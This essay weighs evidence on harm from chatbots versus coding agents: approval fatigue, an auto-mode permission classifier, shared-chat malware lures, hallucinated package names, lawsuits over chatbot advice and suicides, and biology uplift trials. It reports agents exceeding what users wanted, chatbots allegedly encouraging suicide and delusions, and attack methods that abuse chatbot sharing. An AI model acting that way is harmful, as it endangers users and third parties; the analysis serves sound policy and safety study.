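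Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published these results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers were also working on someone else's code and had nothing at stake, whereas a developer connected to a live database would presumably read more carefully. The 89% means little without a false-alarm rate, which Anthropic doesn't give for this test, because a classifier could catch every dangerous command by blocking all commands.

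Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that auto mode's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions. The classifier also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, often because it mistook a vague request for permission. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a separate benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some overreach when the instructions were ambiguous. Anthropic warned against using auto mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. That warning is sensible, but the test suggests that careful review is rare.

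Data from real sessions support the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users choose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

Researchers with no product to sell have found similar habits. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without close review, such as running a destructive command or reading a file of passwords. The figure was 67% among the other respondents, and the difference could be due to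 chance.

Warnings may not help much either. In the same survey, 70% of those who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they did because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. The sample was not representative and people described their own behaviour, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

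Part of the trouble is that approval prompts often don't show what the code will do. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in real products display a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. The same paper examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some cases involved both).

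### Is pasting any safer than approving?

Pasting a command takes more effort than clicking "allow", which probably makes people somewhat more careful. They have to select the command, switch windows and press Enter, and could reconsider at any point. They also paste far fewer commands than a busy agent proposes. The early-session figure of 17% is therefore a better starting point for them than the 5% figure, which describes people who had already answered at least 50 prompts.

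Copying and running a command takes effort, but that doesn't mean the person has checked it. They have already decided to use it, and the extra steps show how much they want the result. With a permission prompt, the user at least has to say whether the command should run, whereas a chatbot's answer explains how to run it, often with a reassuring account of what it does. The same model wrote the command and the explanation, so if it is wrong about the command, it may well be wrong in the explanation too.

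Most users of coding agents know some programming, but anyone might ask a chatbot how to fix a slow computer. Someone who doesn't know what `rm` does can read the command carefully and still miss the danger. Experienced people can miss problems too. *Beware EviLLM* (Ryu, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a small user study of people experienced in programming and security, in which 17 of 21 participants did not notice security flaws that the researchers had planted in code from ChatGPT. Those flaws were presumably subtler than a command that wipes a disk.

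People who paste commands from a chatbot therefore probably catch more than one dangerous command in seven, but it would be optimistic to assume that they catch most. A chatbot provider could measure this by repeating Anthropic's test in a chat window, putting a harmless command that looks dangerous in one answer and counting how many people paste it. Until someone does, a regulator has little basis for treating a chatbot's user as a much better safeguard than an agent's user. The chatbot might still deserve a lower tier because it leads to fewer commands being run, but that reason doesn't depend on anyone reading carefully.

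### The shared-chat attack

In December 2025, a Mac owner searched Google for how to clear disk space. The top results included links to two conversations, one with ChatGPT and one with Grok, xAI's chatbot. The owner opened the ChatGPT conversation and, following its instructions, pasted a command into the terminal. The command installed software that stole passwords and other data, according to *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust* by Huntress, the security company that investigated the infection.

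The owner relied on several things that are usually reliable. Google normally ranks useful pages highly. The web address belonged to ChatGPT, and the page looked like any other ChatGPT answer, with numbered steps and assurances that personal data would be safe. Pasting commands from the web is a normal way to fix a computer. But an attacker had created the conversation, published it with ChatGPT's sharing feature and pushed it up the search results. IT Brew's *With shared AI chats, malware masquerades as help* reports that the victim had clicked a sponsored result, and that Google suspended the accounts linked to the campaign.

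The attacker wanted to steal the data, and it is unclear whether the model even wrote the instructions. Jonathan Semon, an analyst at Huntress, told IT Brew that attackers could have made the platform display text from an outside file as if it were the chatbot's answer. The victim never asked ChatGPT anything, and the same instructions in a forum post might have worked just as well. The case therefore doesn't show how often a chatbot gives a dangerous command to someone who asks it for help.

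The case is still evidence about whether people check code before running it. The computer's owner read the instructions, found them plausible and ran the command. Huntress found other versions of the same conversation on both platforms, but it investigated only one victim and did not count how many people opened such a page and closed it without running the command. The case therefore shows that some readers fall for the trick, but not how often.

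Attackers have since used other chatbots. Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface* describes a shared Claude conversation made to look like an Apple Support guide, with instructions to paste a command that stole readers' passwords. In July 2026, attackers used a page made with Claude's publishing feature to hit more than 29 organisations. These shouldn't be counted with the pasting cases, because the page offered a fake app to download. The page carried Anthropic's standard notice that the content was user-generated and unverified, but this evidently wasn't enough. Semon has suggested that shared conversations carry a more specific warning not to run commands or download anything.

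Apple added a warning about pasting text into the Terminal app in macOS 26.4, released in March 2026, according to Cult of Mac. Apple's *Terminal and script protections* says the warning applies to text pasted from a web browser or messaging app, regardless of its content. It appears only if the user hasn't opened Terminal for more than 30 days and has no common developer tools installed. Users can override it, but Apple's *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script* advises them to do so only if they are certain what the command does. A separate check monitors a pasted command as it runs and can block known malware.

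Apple's design avoids one cause of approval fatigue, because people who use Terminal every week never see the warning. It also shows that pasted commands can have technical safeguards. A chatbot's provider can't install them, but an agent's operator can build such checks into the scaffold. So an agent can do more harm without a person involved, but its operator also has more places to stop that harm.

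### Packages that do not exist

Some dangerous code looks harmless even to an expert. Programmers install packages, which are bundles of ready-made code, by name from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can register one of these invented names and upload malware under it, a trick known as slopsquatting. Anyone who then runs the model's install command gets the attacker's code.

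Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put almost 40,000 programming questions to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages mentioned in the answers did not exist. The better commercial models of 2024 had similar rates, so two years of progress in coding had not solved the problem. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach several companies' customers.

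Attackers do not seem to have exploited this much. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 (about 1.1%) were on the registries within about six months. One of the 25 had contained malware, though Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others. About 4.4% of package mentions were invented, so if registrations were spread evenly, roughly one mention in 2,000 would point to an invented name that someone had since registered, and many of those registrations would be harmless. But registration is free, and the models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

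A person is unlikely to spot an invented package name by reading the command, because more than half of the 104 shared names are a single edit away from the name of a real package. If nobody has registered the name, the installation fails. If an attacker has, the installation succeeds, and the model seems to have been right. Looking the name up first is not enough either. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026), a small study of models that people run on their own computers, found that half of the invented names its detector flagged already belonged to registered lookalikes of well-known projects.

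Software can check packages better than a human reader can. Raj and Sahu's detector examines a package's name and its record on the registry, and an agent could run such a check before installing anything. Churilov did not test agents but notes that letting a model look packages up could eliminate the invented names. A chatbot without tools can't look anything up, although its provider could check the names before displaying a reply. On this risk, a well-built agent may be safer than a text-only system. An agent that installs whatever its model suggests would be worse than either, because the malware would run without anyone seeing the name.

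### Flaws in code that people keep

Most unsafe code does its job but contains an accidental vulnerability that an attacker can exploit later, perhaps after the programmer has shipped it to thousands of users. The best records of such flaws come from public software projects, where each saved change, called a commit, has an author. Coding tools often sign the commits they help to write, so researchers can find those commits.

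Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* traces publicly reported vulnerabilities back to the commits that introduced them. Between May 2025 and 24 March 2026, it linked 78 to AI tools and rated 43 of them critical or high severity. It scanned 46,831 security advisories, but only 24% had a fix it could trace, and the 78 are about 0.7% of those. The monthly count rose from 6 in January 2026 to 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. Some of that rise may reflect more people using these tools.

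The tracker cannot identify code that someone copied from a chat window as AI-written. As Georgia Tech SSLab's *About Vibe Security Radar* explains, the tracker detects AI involvement only when a tool has left an explicit signature, and pasted code normally carries the name of the person who pasted it. The data will therefore make agents and coding assistants look responsible for nearly all AI-written vulnerabilities, whatever their actual share. A regulator who used these counts to justify exempting text-only systems would be treating missing data as evidence of safety.

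Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined far more code in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, but their study had the same limitation. They ran automated checkers on about 302,600 signed commits in 6,299 projects, before and after each change. The checkers found 22,687 new security issues, concentrated in 1.7% of the commits. AI tools introduced about one and a half times as many security issues as they fixed. Of all the problems they introduced, most of which were untidy code rather than security issues, 22.7% remained in the project's latest version. Many of the security issues were risky patterns that nobody may ever exploit, and the study did not include human commits for comparison.

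Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Code in the Wild*, trained software to recognise AI-written code without relying on signatures. They applied it to more than 7,000 code changes linked to known vulnerabilities and concluded that humans had introduced over 75% of the flaws. They also report that flaws from AI last longer when human review is shallow. This method could in principle cover pasted code, but the detector was right only about 72% of the time. Its published scores imply that it labelled about 29% of human-written test files as AI-written. At that rate, it might attribute a quarter of the flaws to AI even if AI had introduced none.

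The closest data on chatbots come from *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025), a study of 7,703 public files credited to AI tools. The tool was ChatGPT in 91.5% of cases, so much of this code probably came from a chat window. Schreiber and Tippe found no identifiable vulnerability in 87.9% of the code, which leaves about one file in eight with a possible flaw. People who openly credit ChatGPT may be more careful than those who don't.

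Whether such flaws reach the public depends on how many developers look for them. In a survey of more than 1,100 developers by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, 96% did not fully trust AI-written code, but only 48% said they always verified it before committing it. Similarly, half of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of it. Since people tend to overstate their diligence, the true shares who check are probably lower. Developers who mean to check may also struggle to do so. Among Wu and colleagues' respondents, 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the amount of code agents produce, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible.

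A developer who always verifies code before committing it may still run it before reading it. Running the code is the easiest way to see whether it works, so many people will do that first and review it afterwards. A later review is soon enough for an ordinary vulnerability, which does no harm until the software is in use, but too late for a command that deletes files or a package that steals passwords, because the damage happens on the first run.

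## What do incidents with chatbots show?

No ethics committee would let researchers give people seriously dangerous advice to see whether they follow it, so evidence about the worst outcomes has to come from real cases in which someone consulted a chatbot and then suffered or caused serious harm. Most of these cases became public through lawsuits. Often the only detailed account is the complaint, in which the plaintiff's lawyers choose which messages to quote and make claims that have not been tested at trial.

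Blaming a chatbot for an incident requires knowing what it wrote and whether things would have gone better without it. When the evidence on one point is good, the evidence on the other is often poor.

The chatbots were ChatGPT and Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. Some versions of ChatGPT could already search the web, so they were not strictly text-only. But none of the harm came from a tool call, because in every case a person carried out the harmful act.

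### Medical advice

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), written by the patient's doctors, describes a 60-year-old man who developed bromide poisoning after replacing table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide for three months. He had bought the sodium bromide online after consulting ChatGPT. He came to an emergency department worried that his neighbour was poisoning him, and his blood contained more than 200 times the normal upper limit of bromide. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital detained him for psychiatric care. He recovered during a three-week stay.

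This clinical report leaves little doubt that bromide made the man ill, but ChatGPT's part is less certain. He recalled reading there that bromide could replace chloride, but the doctors never saw the conversation, and they suspect that the answer was about some other use, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer also included bromide. The answer contained a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. The man may have used a different version, so this test is only weak evidence of what he read.

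He had studied nutrition in college, kept to an extremely restrictive diet and distilled his own water. Someone that determined to give up chloride might have found bromide without a chatbot. But he had already searched the literature and found only advice about cutting down on sodium, so ChatGPT may well have supplied the one thing he was missing, a substitute for chloride.

Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI in July 2026. He had spent months asking ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, about symptoms including dizziness and unstable blood pressure. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*, the chatbot allegedly called tenderness in his groin "not something dangerous", although this can be a sign of a blood clot. It also allegedly told him to rest in a recliner and, Quartz (2026) reports, to seek professional help only after eight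 to ten more episodes. He stayed at home, and in July 2025 clots in both lungs nearly killed him.

Winters's case combines two different claims about cause. In Tech Justice Law's press release *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, Winters says that he had serious symptoms for six weeks and that ChatGPT attributed them to something else. On this account, the chatbot delayed his treatment. But FindLaw reports that one of his doctors allegedly blamed the embolism on his long rest in the recliner, which would mean that ChatGPT's advice to rest helped cause the emergency. To show that the chatbot delayed his treatment, Winters would have to establish that he would otherwise have seen a doctor who would have found the problem in time. The
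 claim about rest depends on whether he would have moved around more without the advice, which is not obvious because he kept getting dizzy.

The parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). She died in February (Hill 2026, *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication*). People with epilepsy sometimes die suddenly even while taking their medication, so much will depend on the cause of death and how closely she followed the schedule. It also matters whether she had already decided to stop the medication, because the chatbot may then have affected only how she stopped.

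Checking a chatbot's answer with a professional doesn't help if the chatbot undermines the professional's advice. David Rosenthal, of Washington state, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications and dosages and reassured him when he ignored his doctor, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026). He was later hospitalized with mental health problems.

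### Two teenagers' suicides

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after ten months of using Character.AI. The fullest public account is in a ruling by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), which takes its facts from the complaint filed by his mother, Megan Garcia. The app could only converse, and it was listed as suitable for children of twelve. Garcia alleges that its characters had romantic and sexual conversations with her son and made remarks about suicide. Shortly before his death, he asked one of the characters what it would think if he could come home right away, and it urged him to do so.

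Taken alone, that last reply is harmless, and a filter that checked each message for dangerous words would probably have let it through. Only someone who knew the earlier conversations could have seen what "home" might mean, so a useful check would have had to cover months of conversation.

There are other possible explanations for his death. A therapist had diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media without knowing that he was using Character.AI. His parents had confiscated his phone five days before he died. His decline began after he started using the app, which is consistent with Garcia's account, but also with an unhappy boy turning to the app for comfort and becoming more unhappy for other reasons.

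Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. According to the legal newspaper Daily Journal, his parents' complaint quotes the chatbot telling him that he didn't owe his parents survival and offering to draft a suicide note. His parents also allege that he followed instructions it gave him. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's reply that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts going back several years before he first used it.

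Both accounts could be accurate, since a long chat history could contain both 100 referrals and a few terrible replies. His earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that he would have been in danger even without ChatGPT. But he had described those thoughts in the chat, which made the danger of a bad reply easier to foresee. Unlike the bromide case, which has strong medical evidence but no chat log, this case has a log, and the lawyers disagree about what difference the conversations made.

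### Violence against other people

Tiru Chabba was among those killed when a gunman attacked Florida State University in April 2025. Vandana Joshi, who represents Chabba's estate, sued OpenAI in May 2026. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) summarises the allegations that ChatGPT encouraged the accused gunman's delusions, endorsed his view of himself as sane and rational, and provided information that he used to plan the attack. Joshi also faults OpenAI for having no system to pass such conversations to a human who could consider calling the police.

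OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's argument that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack. A person set on violence can find practical information in many places, but the encouragement ChatGPT allegedly gave would be harder to find elsewhere, because a search engine doesn't assure its users that they are thinking clearly.

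Another suit concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusions. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a patient who first developed psychosis while using a chatbot, but they caution that it is unclear how often chatbots induce psychosis and how often they worsen an existing illness. The same uncertainty applies to the Florida State case, since nobody has shown in court that the accused gunman's delusions began with ChatGPT.

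These cases somewhat weaken the argument that readers are responsible for what they do with a chatbot's answers. It may be fair to expect an adult to bear the risk of a diet he chose, but Soelberg's mother and Chabba had no say in whether anyone followed the chatbot's advice.

### What have the courts decided?

No court has found that a chatbot caused the harm in any of these cases. The most informative ruling came in *Garcia* in May 2025, from Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Character Technologies, the company behind the app, had asked her to dismiss the suit, but she let most of the claims proceed. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim, so the ruling is not evidence of whether Garcia could have proved those allegations.

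The company's main defence was that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. American courts have repeatedly dismissed suits that blamed music, films or video games for a death, and a commentary from the think tank AEI describes the case law supporting the defence as a "mountain". Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, because the company had compared its chatbots to video game characters without explaining what made the chatbots' words expressive.

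Conway drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett of the US Supreme Court, who had asked whether a human being makes an expressive choice when a platform uses a language model to decide which posts to remove. This is a hard question for chatbots too, since developers influence every reply through training but choose none of them individually. FIRE, a free-speech group, complains in its case summary *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that Conway gave the First Amendment only a "cursory analysis". The ruling is indeed brief on this issue, but it left open whether a chatbot's output is speech, and a later court could still decide that it is.

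Strict product liability does not apply to services or ideas, so she also had to decide whether the app was a product. She ruled that it was, so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia had complained that the app did not verify users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human mannerisms. A court can find fault with such features without judging any particular sentence. The distinction resembles the older one between a mushroom guide and an aeronautical chart, but it is harder to apply to a language model, because training may make the model agree with whatever its users believe. Several of the suits against OpenAI depend on whether that tendency is a design defect or an idea that the model expresses.

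Conway ruled narrowly on causation. Florida law does not usually require anyone to prevent another person's suicide unless they have custody of that person, and Garcia conceded that the company did not have physical custody of her son. But Conway accepted that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk they could control by releasing the app. The boy's own act therefore did not defeat the claim at the outset, though it might have under a strict version of the intervening-act principle. Garcia also alleged that she would have stopped her son from using the app if the company had warned her of its dangers, and Conway considered this enough to let the failure-to-warn claim continue.

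In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google, which had licensed the company's technology, agreed to settle a lawsuit linked to a teenager's suicide, as JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports, so no jury heard the evidence. They also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026), and the court papers do not disclose the terms. The settlements are not admissions, since a company might settle because it expects to lose, but also to avoid publicity or a precedent that would bind it in other cases.

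Two later rulings in suits against OpenAI were procedural and did not decide what ChatGPT had caused. In February 2026, a California judge brought twelve cases together as the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In April, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause one of the Soelberg suits because a parallel case in state court would not resolve all of its claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). A law journal article, *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), predicts that negligence claims in these suits will depend on causation and on the facts of each case. If so, even a few verdicts may not produce a general rule.

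Congress could settle whether a chatbot is a product. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. As Rinkerman describes it, the bill would apply product liability to AI systems. Developers could be liable for an unreasonably dangerous system even if someone misused it, as long as the misuse was reasonably foreseeable. The plaintiff would still have to prove causation.

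### The developers' defences

OpenAI often points to its terms of use. When Live Science asked about the bromide case for *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, a spokesperson cited terms under which users should not treat output "as a substitute for professional advice". The company similarly told Winters that ChatGPT is not a doctor. Yet, as The Next Web points out, OpenAI also invites people to upload their health records to ChatGPT Health, and reports that hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT health questions every week. The terms may help the company in court, but they are of little use to a regulator estimating harm, which depends on how people actually use the chatbot.

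Another defence is that users make their own decisions. OpenAI objected to treating chatbots as "the whole story behind people's medical decisions". This objection is surely correct, but a chatbot can still contribute to a decision. The defence suits some cases better than others. The man who ate bromide was an adult running his own experiment. Setzer was 14 and, according to his mother, believed that the character was real. If Winters' account is accurate, he decided to stay at home because the chatbot had misinformed him about the danger.

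OpenAI says it could not have known about the Florida State attack, and it is plausible that it couldn't predict what one user would do. But a company with hundreds of millions of users can be confident that some of them are planning violence, even if it can't identify them. Whether Joshi wins damages may depend on whether OpenAI could have foreseen this particular attack, but a risk tier should depend on how many users planning violence to expect and how the chatbot is likely to respond to them.

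Companies can also reply that they have since fixed the problem. The parents of a young man who died of an overdose sued OpenAI in May 2026, and the company responded that he had used a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. OpenAI has also retired GPT-4o, the model in the Winters case. This is a fair objection to using old cases as evidence about current models. Winters sued a year after he fell ill, and a trial would take longer, so court records will describe models several generations old. Newer models may be safer, or they may fail in ways that have not yet led to a court case.

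American internet companies have traditionally had one more defence, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects them from liability for what other people post. Joshi's lawyers anticipate this defence in her complaint, arguing that it does not apply because OpenAI is itself responsible for creating ChatGPT's replies. That seems right for text that the model composes, and it distinguishes a chatbot from a search engine that links to someone else's page.

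### Can anyone count the incidents?

Incident counts that would let a regulator compare how often chatbots and agents cause harm are hard to find. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses, includes the bromide case, but sorting incidents by product name would not separate chatbots from agents, because products such as ChatGPT have both chat and agent features. Someone would have to check in each case whether software or a person carried out the harmful step.

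Even a perfectly sorted count could point in the wrong direction. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Chatbots | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 billion | 20 million |
| Reported serious incidents | 50 | 10 |
| Reported incidents per million users | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Share of incidents that anyone reports | 1% | 50% |
| Actual incidents per million users | 5 | 1 |

Incident data don't show whether chatbots or agents are more dangerous, because nobody knows the reporting rates well enough. Chatbots look five times as dangerous as agents by the raw count, but agents look ten times as dangerous as chatbots after dividing by the number of users. Correcting for unreported incidents makes chatbots look five times as dangerous again, though the true reporting rates could easily be quite different than the correction assumes.

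Many chatbot harms probably go unreported. An agent that deletes a database leaves a log and an owner with reason to report the loss. The man with bromide poisoning at first told his doctors that he took no medications or supplements, and he described his experiment only after treatment had improved his mental state. Setzer's therapist did not know about the app. If a patient never mentions a chatbot and nobody checks the phone, the case is recorded as an ordinary illness or suicide.

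Lawsuits distort the picture in the other direction by making the most tragic cases highly visible. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists eight cases that the plaintiffs described in their motion, five of which involve a death. A few law firms bring many of these suits. Tech Justice Law, which represents Winters, was also involved in the Raine and overdose suits. In October it announced three more, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law, 2026). These lawyers want to change how the companies behave, so it makes sense for them to choose cases with severe injuries, sympathetic clients and damning chat logs. The cases they choose are therefore not a representative sample of chatbot incidents.

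Coincidence alone will also produce many alarming stories. Suppose that 200 million people ask a chatbot about their health in a given week, and that one person in 1,000 has a pulmonary embolism each year, roughly the right order of magnitude. Then about 3,800 of them would have one that week even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Winters' lawyers can quote replies about his symptoms, so his case does not rest on timing alone. But a database entry that records only that someone used a chatbot and then fell ill is very weak evidence that the chatbot harmed the person.

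Incident databases have no entries for people whom a chatbot helped. A hospital doctor writing for Johns Hopkins Medicine describes a patient who had asked a chatbot about a mildly abnormal test result. The chatbot's dramatic recommendation was wrong for this patient, but it prompted them to look at their results and raise the concern with the doctor. If a chatbot sends someone to hospital in time, nobody sues, and the patient may never mention it. Any estimate of the net harm from chatbots would have to include the people they helped.

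In Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, one opponent of the lawsuits warns against imposing liability for harmful behaviour by "a tiny fraction of the audience". The fraction is probably tiny, but chatbots have so many users that it can still be enough people to pose a serious problem for a regulator, even if it is a weak reason to ban the product.

The cases are therefore good evidence that a chatbot's words can lead to serious harm when a reader acts on them. Any one of the disputed stories may be wrong, but it would be surprising if all of them were, given how readily people follow a chatbot's advice in experiments. The cases are enough to reject an exemption based on the idea that a system without tools can't contribute to a death, but not to set a tier, because no number of them shows how often such harm happens.

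Hospitals and poison centres could collect better evidence. The doctors in the bromide case already urge colleagues to consider where patients get their health information. If staff routinely asked about chatbots and recorded the answers, researchers could compare patients who had consulted one with similar patients who had not. They could also count both the patients who came in sooner and those who came in too late.

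## Can a system that only writes contribute to a catastrophe?

The people in these cases came to harm one or a few at a time. Laws on catastrophic risk deal with much larger events (SB 53's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries), and it is less obvious that a system could contribute to one just by writing. It might help someone build a weapon, reveal something that is dangerous for anyone to know, or influence very many people at once.

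### Help with a weapon

A chatbot that advises someone on a biological weapon adds to the risk only if that person gets further than they would have with textbooks and a search engine. Researchers call the difference uplift. To measure it, they randomly assign people to work with or without a language model, give both groups internet access, and compare how many succeed. If 10% succeed without the model and 20% with it, the uplift is twofold.

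Quizzing a model alone can't measure how much it would help a beginner. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026). But a beginner still has to ask the right question, recognise a wrong answer and carry out the correct instructions by hand.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a large trial in a real laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy. About half the participants had only the internet, while the others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without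 the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. No model operated any equipment, so the models could affect the laboratory work only through what participants did.

The main test was whether people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2%), and so did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance, so the trial found no uplift on this test.

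The study by Hong and colleagues could also have missed a large effect, because so few people finished. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Given the control group's actual success rate, the study had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results are compatible with models cutting the success rate to a quarter of what it would be without them, and with models multiplying it by 2.6.

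The secondary results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The people with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Across the tasks, their group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated an uplift of about 1.4-fold on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main test, but it makes a very large uplift from mid-2025 models unlikely.

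Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because people learn manual techniques more easily by watching than by reading. This supports the idea that the need for hands-on skill prevents much of the harm that a chatbot's text could otherwise enable.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that skill was the only obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues went back to the participants' chats and notebooks for one task, in which people had to choose materials on a computer before starting any bench work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the group with models as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, so the bench work looked very hard. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that many had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right materials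 with the right method, which makes the success rate 41%, about twice the 21% that the original count implies.

They attribute part of the failure to wrong advice from the models. The 29 may have been more able, so better advice might not have brought the others up to 41%. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. The 2025 trial is therefore a poor guide to how much a current model would help a beginner.

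Even the 2025 models helped a great deal with tasks that need no laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners difficult biology problems and up to 13 hours for the longest of them. People with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. The study had only 57 participants, and they knew which group they were in. The models often did better alone than with their users, as in the medical trial by Bean and colleagues. Despite the safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting risky information out of the models.

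*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that uplift for experts matters more than uplift for novices and will come first. This is plausible, because an expert can carry out correct instructions and notice wrong ones.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the company's tests of the model, describes an exercise with more capable users. Five biologists with doctorates each worked with a specialist in language models for 16 hours on a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Two of the teams had an expert in plant diseases. Independent graders could not reliably tell the experts' plans from the generalists', and seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. The exercise had no comparison group working without the model, so it did not measure uplift, and the sample of five teams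 was very small. But it suggests that a good model can largely make up for a trained biologist's lack of knowledge in a neighbouring field.

In separate tests of weapons scenarios, biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median uplift score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in adjacent fields. None scored it at the level of a world-leading specialist. The model also invented figures and made errors of scale. Users who knew how to challenge it tended to catch these mistakes, while others carried them forward. Expertise therefore reduces the risk from the model's errors, but it also makes the model more useful to an expert who intends harm.

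In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). That wording does not establish that anyone intended to build a weapon.

Uplift is hard to convert into a probability of catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the laboratory trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This estimate is only an informed guess. Experts and superforecasters had expected 27% of participants with access to AI models to finish the central tasks in 2025, but only 5.2% did.

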